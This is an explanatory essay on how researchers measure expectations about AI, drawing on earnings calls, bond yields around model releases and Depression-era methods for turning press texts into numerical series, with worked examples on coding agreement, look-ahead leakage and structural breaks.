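The simplest method is to count the earnings calls that mention a word. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI" Over the Past 10 Years*, searched for "AI" in calls held between 15 March and 11 June 2026 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It appeared in 337 of 498 calls, or 68%. The average was 164 calls over the previous five years and 103 over the previous ten. This method doesn't measure how much of each call was about AI.

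Butters also applied the index's current membership to earlier years. Keeping the list of companies fixed avoids some composition effects, but it lets later events affect the older figures. For example, a company that joined the index in 2025 because its AI business had boomed counts in the 2018 figure, while a company that has since dropped out does not.

A second method adds tone. Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, first found every sentence that contained a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". They then counted the positive and negative words in those sentences, using a standard dictionary for financial texts:

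AI sentiment = (positive words − negative words) / all sentences in the call

Suppose a call has 400 sentences, and the ones about AI contain 12 positive words and 4 negative ones. Its score is (12 − 4)/400, or 0.02. A call that discusses AI for an hour in neutral language scores zero.

Kalyani and Li called a company "AI-positive" if its score was more than one standard deviation above the 2012 to 2025 average. The share of these companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025. The increase is too large to doubt, but its exact size depends on the threshold. Since the average includes the recent boom, a company that was unusually enthusiastic by the standards of 2016 may not count as positive.

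The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used a language model to read sentences about productivity in about 490,000 calls from 2000 to 2025. The model recorded whether each passage also concerned AI, whether it described productivity as rising or falling, and whether it was about the past, present or future. Almost none of the productivity sentences mentioned AI before ChatGPT, but roughly 15% did by the end of 2025.

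The 15% is a share of the sentences about productivity, not of everything executives said. The whole dataset contains 910,955 productivity sentences, or about 1.9 per call. At that average rate, 15% amounts to about one sentence on AI and productivity in every three or four calls. AI has become a common way to talk about productivity, which is itself a small part of most calls.

### Belief or fashion

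An executive may mention AI because she expects it to change her business, because an analyst asked about it, or because investors seem to like hearing about it. One clue is whether executives describe gains as achieved or expected. About 95% of the sentences on AI and productivity described future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences on productivity. The St. Louis Fed found the same pattern in 2023 and 2025, so executives had not begun to report more of the AI gains as achieved. Their statements are clearly expectations, but most of the reasons for making them do not require executives to say when the gains will come.

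In 95% of the AI-related sentences about productivity, executives described it as increasing. *AI Optimism and Uncertainty* (Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of all AI-related sentences, found that a year after ChatGPT's release just over 30% were optimistic, 10% were pessimistic and the rest were neutral. Companies also expressed more uncertainty about AI than before. The sentences about productivity therefore make executives seem more uniformly hopeful than they were about AI as a whole.

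Spending is a better test of a company's beliefs than its statements because it costs money. In the first three quarters of 2025, investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by others. But Kalyani and Li found that almost all of this came from the largest companies. Physical investment by AI-positive companies grew by 11%, and the largest, mainly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points. Many of the other companies that spoke positively about AI did not invest much more.

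The smaller companies may still have been sincere, because they can rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft instead of building data centres, and rent does not count as investment. The largest companies said they were building because customers wanted more capacity. Their spending is good evidence that they expected high demand for AI services over the next several years, but that expectation would be reasonable whether human-level AI was five or fifty years away.

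Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, tried to separate substance from fashion in earnings calls directly. His program converted each answer in a call, and the abstracts of influential computer science papers from the previous three years, into lists of 384 numbers that represent their meaning. The closer an answer's numbers were to those of the abstracts, the more the answer resembled current research. He compared this measure with a count of the phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

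Companies whose calls resembled research had higher market values relative to their assets, and their capital spending grew faster for about a year. The number of fashionable phrases was not significantly related to market value. Investors therefore seem to distinguish between executives who explain how a system works and those who only mention AI often. But Soto found no significant effect on productivity or employment, and the effect on share prices faded within about three months.

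His measure relies on hindsight because he chose each year's 100 most-cited papers using citation counts from October 2024. A 2012 paper that few people noticed until later could affect which companies seemed up to date in 2013. The measure also covers all of computer science, so a company can score well by discussing computing topics other than AI.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

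Bond prices are useful evidence because nobody sets them to impress people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a blog post, and later in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), that bond prices can show whether investors expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Their argument is about real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

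Imagine a woman who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $51,000 next year. She can spend another dollar now, or lend it and spend the repayment next year. An extra dollar matters less to people the more they already spend, and in the simplest version of the theory its value is proportional to 1 divided by their spending. Suppose she is also slightly impatient and requires 1% more to wait a year. She will lend only if the interest rate, r, is high enough:

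1 + r = 1.01 × (51,000 / 50,000), so r ≈ 3%

Now suppose she expects AI to raise her spending by 30%, to $65,000. She has little reason to save for a year in which she will be much richer, so she needs a much higher rate:

1 + r = 1.01 × (65,000 / 50,000), so r ≈ 31%

If most people think this way, few want to lend and many want to borrow, which pushes up the rate for everybody. Economists write the general rule as:

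r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of spending, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending that varies from year to year. Chow and colleagues use 1% for ρ and 1 for σ, which gives the same 3% and 31%.

The chance of dying also belongs in ρ, because nobody benefits from savings after human extinction. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate from 3% to about 8%. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect either great wealth or catastrophe. Share prices are harder to interpret because good AI could increase companies' profits, but higher interest rates would make those future profits worth less today, and extinction would make them worth nothing.

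At the end of 2022, the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not see a high probability of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone.

### What low rates can rule out

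The formula assumes that people know future growth for certain. Chow and colleagues explain that when growth is uncertain, investors give less weight to futures in which they would be rich, because an extra dollar would be worth little to them there. A small chance of explosive growth therefore affects bond yields surprisingly little.

Take a bond that pays one dollar in thirty years, after inflation. Suppose growth will be 2% for twenty years, and there is a probability p that it will then jump to 30% for the last ten. With the same values for ρ and σ, the bond's price today is:

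price = (1 − p) × e^(−0.9) + p × e^(−3.7)

The exponent 0.9 comes from thirty years at 3%, and 3.7 comes from twenty years at 3% plus ten years at 31%. The yield, or average yearly return, is −ln(price) / 30.

| Chance of explosive growth after 20 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only a third of a percentage point to the rate, which an ordinary change in the economy could hide. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors didn't think explosive growth was nearly certain, but poor evidence that they gave it no chance. The actual rate of 1.6% was also below the 3% that the formula gives for normal growth, so other factors were already lowering rates.

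In 2022, low interest rates did not clearly conflict with expert surveys. A 30-year bond bought that year would mature in 2052, eight years before the date by which AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Chow and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next ten years or more. However, many of the observations overlap in time and the four economies tend to move together, so the chart has fewer independent cases than points. The British data start in 1985, but the US data start in 1999, so the method can't recover what American investors expected during the expert-systems boom.

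One objection to the theory, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new goods as well as more of the same ones. Someone who expects an age-reversing treatment to go on sale in 2045 might save more today to afford it, even if they expect to be rich by then.

Another objection is that if AI enriches only a few people, everyone else will keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people have the most influence on bond prices, and that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit the whole economy. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. If that model is right, we can infer very little from low rates about whether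 investors expect AGI.

### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how yields changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields for 30 trading days (about six weeks) before and after each release, and also tried 15 trading days on each side.

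Yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the decline lasted for weeks. It began before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The decline in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases that seemed to be good news about the speed of progress.

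To check whether chance could explain this, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and measured the changes in yields around them. In another test, they kept the release dates and shifted the yield series forwards or backwards. The table gives the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. They adjusted the figures for testing many bonds at once.

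| Releases | Days on each side | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| AGI forecast moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |

The result for all releases has a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard among researchers, only with the shorter window and random dates. Andrews and Farboodi prefer the longer window for their main analysis. The evidence is stronger for the releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward.

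### Rival explanations

Yields move for many reasons, including inflation, Federal Reserve decisions and trouble at banks. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis without each possible combination of one, two or three dates. Yields still fell around the good-news releases, though the result was sometimes no longer statistically significant. At longer maturities, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news.

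A more serious difficulty is that there are so many releases that their windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the study covers only about 800 trading days. A typical day therefore falls within more than two windows, and in 2025, with sixteen release dates, within about four. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, which works well only if releases have similar effects that add up. The study also has few days far from any release to use for comparison.

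Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared bond yields around the release of closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases, rose by about the same amount around open ones, and hardly changed when he combined the two groups. Forecasts of AGI shifted in similar ways around both kinds of release, so the difference in yields is hard to explain as a response to AI progress in general. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference according to whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's result, though his sample of models was different.

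If the decline is real, its direction is still a puzzle, because the simple theory says that good news about AI should raise yields. Read literally, Andrews and Farboodi's model implies that each release lowered expected growth in spending by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Multiplied by 30 releases, that would be 1.47 or 2.93 points. They consider these effects surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

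- AI may move wealth to people who own shares. Workers who fear for their wages would then save more in safe bonds, even if the economy as a whole grew faster.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income, and some of that money would go into bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more taxes and make US government debt safer. But the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

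In the literal reading, investors become more pessimistic about growth, while in the other explanations they may become more optimistic. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* gives an optimistic explanation, in which AI raises growth in the long run but lowers interest rates for now through extra saving and better government finances. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain value when yields fall.

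None of the explanations clearly accounts for why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the average probability rose slightly even around the 13 releases that pushed the AGI date later. But almost all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023.

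The share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the AI companies, showed no clear response to the releases either, though one might expect it to react more than government bonds do. Investors may already have known enough about each model that its release barely changed their expectations for Nvidia's sales. Still, the lack of a reaction is another reason for caution about the bond result.

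### What each of them gains

Market analysts earn money by selling reports to companies, and BCC charged $3,750 for its AI study, according to KMWorld. High forecasts are probably easier to sell, because a vendor looking for investors would rather quote a forecast of $8 billion than one of $900 million. Analysts lose little if they are wrong, since customers have paid long before the forecast year arrives. Analysts could also be close to the industry they assessed. The chief executives of two expert-systems companies spoke at the 1989 roundtable where INPUT presented its findings.

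Executives want shareholders to believe that their company has a good future. They have more to lose than analysts if they mislead shareholders, because shareholders can sue. But US law gives companies some protection for forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with warnings. Promising future gains from AI is therefore safer than falsely claiming past ones, which may be one reason so many of the statements are about the future. In a year when investors reward talk of AI, executives will probably overstate their beliefs on earnings calls.

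Bond traders have no audience to impress, but a trader can buy a thirty-year bond without any view on AI in thirty years, since he may plan to sell it next month. Someone who was sure in 2022 that AI would transform the economy by 2040 could have bet on higher interest rates and still lost money for years before other investors agreed. She also had no reason to bet on human extinction, because she couldn't collect if she was right.

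Traders may not have thought much about the question. In March 2026, Basil Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

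## Turning narrative sources into a numerical series

Most of the surviving evidence of what people expected from AI in the 1980s is in words, which must be turned into numbers to compare it with later surveys. Economists who study the Great Depression have a similar problem, because surveys of expected prices and output began decades later. Their methods are useful models for a history of AI expectations.

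Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of articles in each year expected human-level machines within twenty years. She would work in this order:

1. Fix one question to ask of every text.
2. Choose the publications.
3. Draw texts from each period.
4. Write a coding rule, which explains how to turn a passage into a category or a number.
5. Score the texts.
6. Have several people score some of the same texts, and measure how often they agree.
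7. Combine the scores into one figure for each month or year.
8. Compare the result with a survey from years when one exists.

### Inflation expectations in 1933

*Inflation Expectations and Recovery from the Depression in 1933* (Jalil and Rua, 2015) examines whether Americans began to expect inflation in the spring of 1933. US industrial production rose by 57% between March and July, and the leading explanation is that Roosevelt revived the economy by convincing people that prices would rise. No one had surveyed people's inflation expectations at the time, and economists' later estimates for that spring ranged from −11.75% to +12.39% a year.

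Jalil and Rua first counted articles in five newspapers. The number containing the word "inflation" rose from 340 in March to 1,247 in April. This count measures attention, which can differ from expectations. It fell after May, although the magazines they read closely still carried predictions of inflation in July. Use of the word "deflation" never surged in the same way, even though other historians have found that people expected deflation early in the Depression. Jalil and Rua suggest that people came to expect it gradually, without any sudden news to report.

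They then read five business publications that made forecasts, and recorded when each one predicted inflation.

| Publication | Prediction of inflation, 1933 | Number predicting it so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Business Week* | 19 April | 1 of 5 |
| *Magazine of Wall Street* | 29 April | 2 of 5 |
| *Review of Economic Statistics* | 15 May | 3 of 5 |
| *Moody's Investment Survey* | 18 May | 4 of 5 |
| *Standard Trade and Securities* | 24 May | 5 of 5 |

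The last column is a small numerical series with no composition effect, because the same five publications are counted throughout. *Standard Trade and Securities* and *Moody's* clearly changed their forecasts, since both had played down the chance of inflation in early May. But the series shows only the direction of the change, because the forecasters gave no figures, and the *Review of Economic Statistics* allowed for anything from moderate to wild inflation.

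The method can also detect a fall in expectations. *Inflation Expectations in the U.S. in Fall 1933* (Jalil and Rua, 2017) found that inflation expectations moderated that autumn, after mixed messages from Roosevelt's government.

### Texts that answer a different question

Mathy and Stekler (2017), in *Was the Deflation of the Depression Anticipated?*, also wanted to know what people expected to happen to prices, but the statements they scored were about business activity. They inferred price expectations from these statements because forecasters at the time believed that prices and output rose and fell together. After early 1930 the business press kept expecting output to recover, so Mathy and Stekler concluded that the business community could not have expected prices to keep falling.

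This conclusion depends on how closely output and prices are linked. In the three decades before the Depression, the correlation between them was 0.43, so they often moved differently. Jalil and Rua cite two studies of press statements about prices themselves. One found overwhelming evidence that people expected deflation at the start of the Depression, and the other found deflationary expectations in 1930 and 1931. These studies are better evidence on this question because they didn't have to infer price expectations from something else.

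A historian of AI who treated 1980s forecasts of expert-systems sales as evidence of optimism about human-level machines would be making a similar inference, but the link between those two is even weaker than the link between output and prices.

### Choosing and sampling the texts

The largest project of this kind is the economic policy uncertainty index of Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016). It measures how often American newspapers discuss uncertainty about what the government will do to the economy. A computer counts each article that contains at least one word from each of three lists, on the economy, uncertainty and policy. The modern index uses ten newspapers, and a historical version based on six goes back to 1900.

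Using several newspapers makes the index less dependent on one editor's interests. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith, O'Connor and colleagues, 2020) applied the same word lists to *The New York Times* alone. For 1990 to 2006, the result correlated at only 0.68 with the ten-newspaper index. A series on AI from a single newspaper could differ just as much from a broader one.

To check the computer's classifications, Baker and colleagues had students read and label 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012. They set a target number of articles for each period, then drew articles at random for each newspaper and month. The students read the articles in random order. If they had read them chronologically and become stricter with practice, uncertainty would have seemed to fall over the century.

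Only 0.5% of newspaper articles contained words from both the economy list and the uncertainty list, so Baker and colleagues sampled from that group to avoid reading thousands of irrelevant articles. As a result, the students could not find articles that the two lists had missed. Keith and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that it "remains unclear" whether the government will encourage small businesses to hire. The sentence expresses uncertainty about policy, but the uncertainty list contained only "uncertain" and "uncertainty". Similarly, checking the results of a search for "artificial intelligence" would not reveal how many articles about electronic brains the search had missed.

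### Turning words into scores

In *Expectations and forecasting during the Great Depression*, Mathy and Stekler (2017) read *The New York Times* and the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, a business weekly, and gave each statement a numerical score by hand. They adapted their method from an earlier study by Goldfarb, Stekler and David.

| Type of statement | Score |
|---|---|
| Vigorous recovery | +1 |
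| Rapid recovery | +3/4 |
| Strong recovery | +1/2 |
| Mild recovery | +1/4 |
| Seasonal or offsetting changes | 0 |
| Mild decline | −1/4 |
| Steady decline | −1/2 |
| Rapid decline | −3/4 |
| Vigorous decline | −1 |
| Disastrous collapse in output | −3/2 |
| Worst downturn in US history | −2 |

They gave separate scores to statements about the present and the future. If a banker said that business was declining rapidly but would recover mildly by autumn, he would get −3/4 for the present and +1/4 for the future. A single score for mood would average these to −1/4 and hide the improvement he expected. Statements about AI need separate scores too, because a journalist can think that today's programs are useless and still expect much better ones within ten years.

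The scale extends further down than up. Mathy and Roatta (2018), in *Forecasting the 1937-1938 Recession*, explain that it is wider than the original one to allow for how severe the recession had become by 1933. The people who designed the scale therefore knew the outcome when they chose its range. The uneven range can distort averages. If one forecaster predicts a vigorous recovery and another a disastrous collapse, their average is −1/4, the score for a mild decline, which neither expects. With a lowest score of −1, the average would have been zero.

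The researcher also chooses the distances between the scores, since nobody can show that a "rapid" decline is exactly one and a half times as bad as a "steady" one. Predictions that name a year avoid this problem, although reducing them to a single date requires its own rules. Most texts give no date, and for these a researcher might do better to report the share in each category than to average the scores.

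### Agreement between readers

A rule for scoring statements is useful only if different people apply it in much the same way. Mathy and Roatta each scored the press of 1937 and 1938, then discussed their differences or averaged the scores. This gives every statement a single score, but readers can judge how clear the rule was only from the scores given before the discussion.

Baker and colleagues spent six months designing their check and another eighteen months running it. In a pilot, they and their students labelled 2,000 articles, which helped them write a 65-page guide to difficult cases. Each new student then labelled at least 100 practice articles. During the main study, the team met weekly and assigned about a quarter of the articles to more than one student.

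When Keith and colleagues re-examined the labels, they found that only 16% of the articles had been labelled by more than one person. On those articles, two readers agreed 80% of the time. With 43% of the labels positive, they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance, so they achieved about 60% of the possible improvement:

(0.80 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.6

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between readers, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Keith and colleagues report an alpha of 0.60, which is moderate for a project with so much training.

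More training might not have helped much, because some articles are ambiguous. Keith and colleagues asked ten new readers to label 37 of the articles. Their labels matched the original ones 70% of the time when the original readers had agreed, but only 50% when they had not. This evidence is preliminary, because the sample was small and the instructions were shorter, but it suggests that researchers should publish disagreements instead of treating them all as mistakes. Careful readers could likewise disagree about a 1985 article saying that computers "may one day" reason like people.

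### Combining the scores

Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's monthly count by the number of articles it published that month. They then rescale the resulting series so that each varies by the same amount, average them, and set the long-run average to 100. Without the division, uncertainty would seem to rise whenever a newspaper published more articles, and without the rescaling, a newspaper with large swings would dominate the index.

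They also used the students' labels to choose the policy words the computer would look for. They tested about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate words and kept the one with the lowest sum of two error rates, for articles wrongly included and articles wrongly left out. "Tax" was left off the final list because it brought in too many irrelevant articles, such as one about taxable and tax-exempt securities. For the historical index, they added "tariff" and "war" to the policy words, and words such as "commerce" to the economy list, to suit older newspapers.

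The final index closely followed one based on the students' labels, with a correlation of 0.86 for quarterly figures from 1985 to 2012 and 0.93 for yearly figures from 1900 to 2010. The difference between the two quarterly series was also unrelated to economic growth. This matters because errors that were more common in recessions would have made uncertainty seem to rise even if it had not.

Keith and colleagues are less confident in the index. They trained a simple program on the students' labels, and it agreed with people slightly more often than the word lists did (76% compared with 70%). But when they applied both methods to *The New York Times* from 1987 to 2007, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.38. The program's estimate of the share of positive articles also varied, from about 20% when they counted the articles it labelled positive to about 40% when they averaged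 the probabilities it assigned. They think the program may have been biased towards the share in its training data, which was unusually high because all those articles contained words about the economy and uncertainty.

Two reasonable scoring methods can produce quite different series from the same newspaper, so a researcher who finds that expectations of AI rose in 1983 should check whether the rise also appears with another method.

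Even a perfect count of articles would reflect what journalists consider newsworthy. Of the articles that students labelled as being about policy uncertainty, only 5% mainly discussed a decline in it. If journalists also find news that AI is further away than expected less interesting than news of a breakthrough, a series based on newspapers will show losses of confidence too late or understate them.

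### Checking the series against other evidence

In Mathy and Stekler's study, the scores for current conditions correlated at 0.91 with industrial production, which suggests that researchers can read the business press correctly with this method. The scores for the future correlated at only 0.17 with how the Federal Reserve later described the economy. Mathy and Roatta found a similar pattern in the recession of 1937 and 1938. The press described current conditions fairly well, but its forecasts had slightly negative correlations with production two quarters later. Only seven forecasts in 24 months were negative.

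The scores can be accurate even if they differ from what later happened. If the forecasters expected a recovery that never came, an accurate record of their expectations should match events poorly. Similarly, a series from the 1960s with a forecast of human-level machines by 1985 could be a perfect record of what people believed.

The right comparison for a press series is a survey of people's expectations at the time. One exists for the Depression, though it covers a narrow subject. In *How Could Everyone Have Been So Wrong?*, Klug, Landon-Lane and White studied forecasts by companies that shipped goods by rail and found that the size of the Depression had surprised these companies. Mathy and Roatta describe the forecasts as persistently optimistic, like those in the press. This agreement supports the direction of the press series but can't confirm the size of its scores, because the shippers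 were forecasting their own shipments.

### Language models as coders

Hand scoring is slow, so researchers have long used programs that count positive and negative words. *Measuring News Sentiment* (Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson, 2020) compared many such programs with people's ratings of news articles and found that combining word lists and accounting for negation both improved the results. A program that ignores negation could score "no breakthrough is likely" as optimistic because it contains "breakthrough".

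Language models can follow a written coding rule more flexibly. In *Generative AI, Managerial Expectations, and Economic Activity*, Jha, Qian and colleagues (2025) used one to estimate what executives expected from the American economy. They split transcripts of earnings calls into parts of up to 2,500 words and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to judge from each part how the company expected its optimism about the economy to change over the next quarter. The model chose one of five answers and gave a one-sentence reason. The researchers scored the answers from −1 for "decrease substantially" to +1 for "increase substantially", then averaged the scores for each call.

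The model could also answer that a part contained no information, which was scored as zero, like "no change". Suppose executives say in one part of a call that they expect their optimism to increase, which scores 0.5, and do not mention the economy in the other two parts. The call's score is about 0.17. If they discuss the economy equally hopefully in all three parts the next year, the score triples to 0.5, although they are no more optimistic. The average therefore partly measures how much executives talk about the economy. A series on AI expectations that used this rule would rise when AI became a popular subject, so it would be better to record "no information" as a separate category.

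Jha and colleagues checked the model by reading about a thousand calls alongside its answers. This can catch obvious mistakes, but readers may too easily accept a plausible answer that comes with a reason. A stricter test would have people score the calls without seeing the model's answers, as Baker and colleagues' students did, and then measure agreement.

The executives' scores predicted economic growth slightly better than a well-known survey of professional forecasters when both were in the same statistical model. This makes the scores useful for forecasting, but it doesn't prove that they accurately record what executives believed. The survey covered different people, and an accurate record of mistaken beliefs would have predicted growth badly.

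Jha and colleagues contrast their work with a 2025 study by Leland Bybee, who had a language model answer survey questions about the economy using articles from *The Wall Street Journal*. Researchers can compare these answers with those from real surveys in the same years. Bybee's model had to infer expectations from the news, while Jha and colleagues' model mainly had to find expectations that executives had expressed.

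This difference matters for older texts on AI. A historian could ask a model whether the writer of a 1985 article says when machines will match people, and then check the answer against the article. Or she could ask when a reader of that article would have expected such machines. She would then get an answer for every article, including the many that give no date, but the answer would come partly from the model.

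### Look-ahead leakage

Hindsight can distort anyone's reading of an older text, but this look-ahead leakage is especially severe in language models because they are trained on so much text written after the events. For example, an executive in a 1986 article might predict that every office will have an expert system by 1990. A model trained on accounts of that market's collapse may label the prediction as hype, although a reader in 1986 could have found it sensible. If this happens often, the model will label predictions as hype mainly before slumps, and the series will seem to show that people should have seen the slumps coming.

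Jha and colleagues tested for leakage in two ways. In the first test, they removed company names and dates from the transcripts, so that the model could not easily connect a call with what happened afterwards, and scored the texts again. The new scores still predicted growth. In the second, they scored calls from 2022 to 2024, after the model's training data ended, and companies' scores still predicted their sales. Leakage may therefore explain some of the original result, but not all of it. The second test covers at most twelve quarters, too few to judge predictions of national growth with much confidence.

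Both tests are harder to use on the history of AI. Removing names and dates from a 1985 article would not hide its age if it discussed expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project, and removing those too might leave nothing to score. A historian could check whether the period is still recognizable by asking the model to guess the year of each anonymous text and seeing if it is usually right. The other test cannot work for a 1985 article, because ordinary language models are trained on text from decades after it. Jha and colleagues also repeated their analysis with two other models, which shows that the result does not depend on one model. But models trained on the same history could share the same leakage.

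A proposed remedy for leakage is to train a model only on text from before a cut-off date. A model trained on text up to 1985 would have no information about what happened to expert systems in 1988. This would work only if the training texts were dated reliably, since a book dated 1970 could contain a preface from 1995. Modern examples used to teach the model to follow instructions could also introduce later information.

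Such a model would also have less training text, so it might make more errors in interpreting articles. If a researcher used a 1965 model for articles from 1965 and a 2015 model for articles from 2015, the later model would probably be more accurate. She could then mistake the difference in accuracy for a change in expectations.

### A rise that never happened

Suppose that 30% of texts are truly optimistic about AI in both an old period and a modern one. A coder, whether a person or a program, wrongly labels 10% of the other texts as optimistic in both periods. It recognises 90% of the optimistic modern texts but only 60% of the old ones, perhaps because it misses unfamiliar expressions. For every 100 texts, this is the result:

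| | Old texts | Modern texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truly optimistic | 30 | 30 |
| Optimistic texts that the coder recognises | 18 | 27 |
| Other texts wrongly labelled optimistic | 7 | 7 |
| Total that the coder reports | 25 | 34 |

The coder reports a rise from 25% to 34%, although nothing has changed. Reading more articles would make these figures more precise but not more accurate.

A researcher can correct the figures if she knows the coder's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of optimistic texts that the coder recognises, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out, which is 90% here. If p is the true share of optimistic texts and q is the reported share, then:

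q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the modern texts, p = (0.34 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24 / 0.8 = 30%.

For the old texts, p = (0.25 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.5 = 30%.

She has to measure the error rates separately for each period. If she tested the coder only on modern texts and used its 90% sensitivity for the old ones too, the corrected figure for the old period would be 0.15 / 0.8, or about 19%. The correction would then have increased the false rise from 9 to 11 percentage points.

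The correction also adds uncertainty. If she estimates the old sensitivity from 50 hand-labeled optimistic texts and gets 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The corrected share for the old period could then be anywhere from about 24% to 41%, even if she knows the other figures exactly. If 30% of the texts are optimistic, people would have to read about 170 texts from that period alone to find 50 optimistic ones. The formula also treats their labels as correct, although trained readers often disagree with one another.

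### What researchers have done for AI

Researchers have already applied many of these steps to writing about AI, but mostly in separate studies.

| Step | Writing about AI | Writing about the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Score texts by a written rule | Fast and Horvitz for mood, Armstrong and AI Impacts for dates | Mathy and Stekler |
| Measure agreement between readers | Fast and Horvitz | Baker and colleagues' labels, re-examined by Keith and colleagues |
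| Use language models as coders | St. Louis Fed, Piper and Pearman | Jha and colleagues, Bybee |
| Compare with surveys of expectations | AI Impacts, for collected predictions | Bybee, Jha and colleagues |
| Check labels from different periods | Ryazanov and colleagues, in part | Baker and colleagues |
| Test for look-ahead leakage | No known example | Jha and colleagues |
| Correct for error rates in each period | No known example | No known example |

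Fast and Horvitz's crowd ratings of *The New York Times* come closest to the full procedure, but they measure mood instead of expected dates. Ryazanov and colleagues' checks of danger-related sentences show that the meaning of a label can change within a year. But their readers saw only sentences that the program had selected, so the checks could not measure how many it had missed.

No known study has used the whole procedure to produce a yearly series of when writers expected human-level AI. Such a series could be compared with AI Impacts' surveys for 2016 to 2024. To match them, the expected date should barely change between 2016 and 2022, then move about twelve years earlier by 2023. A series that measured only excitement might also jump after ChatGPT's release, so the years before the release would be a better test.

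Passing that test would not show that the series was accurate for the 1980s, when writers used different words for AI and the coder might miss more of what they meant. The nearest earlier survey is the 1972 poll, which had only 67 respondents and coarse answers. To check the series for those decades, a researcher would have to carefully hand-label texts from the period and see whether different scoring methods gave similar results.

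## Dating a change in expectations

A structural break in a yearly series of expectations is a date at which the level or trend changes by more than its usual variation. For example, the series has a break if horizons fall from about 30 years to about 20 and stay there, but not if they only move between 28 and 32.

### Searching for one break

Suppose that eight yearly surveys gave these median horizons, in years:

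30, 31, 29, 30, 20, 19, 21, 20

In the least-squares method, the researcher tries every possible break. For each one, they average the values before it and the values after it, square each value's difference from the average for its side, and add up the squares. The best break is the one with the smallest total.

- No break: the average is 25, and the total is 25 + 36 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 + 16 + 25 = 204.
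- Break after the third value: the averages are 30 and 22, and the total is 2 + 82 = 84.
- Break after the fourth value: the averages are 30 and 20, and the total is 2 + 2 = 4.

No other date comes close to the last one. Expectations therefore changed at some time between the fourth and fifth surveys.

Adding a break lowers the total in almost any series, even one made of random numbers, because two averages fit better than one. Four high and four low values can appear in 70 orders, and only two keep the groups apart, so the probability of such a clean division by chance is 2/70, or about 3%. This calculation treats each year's value as unrelated to the one before, which is rarely true of opinions. Casini and Perron (2018) warn in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that break tests can be unreliable when neighbouring values are strongly related.

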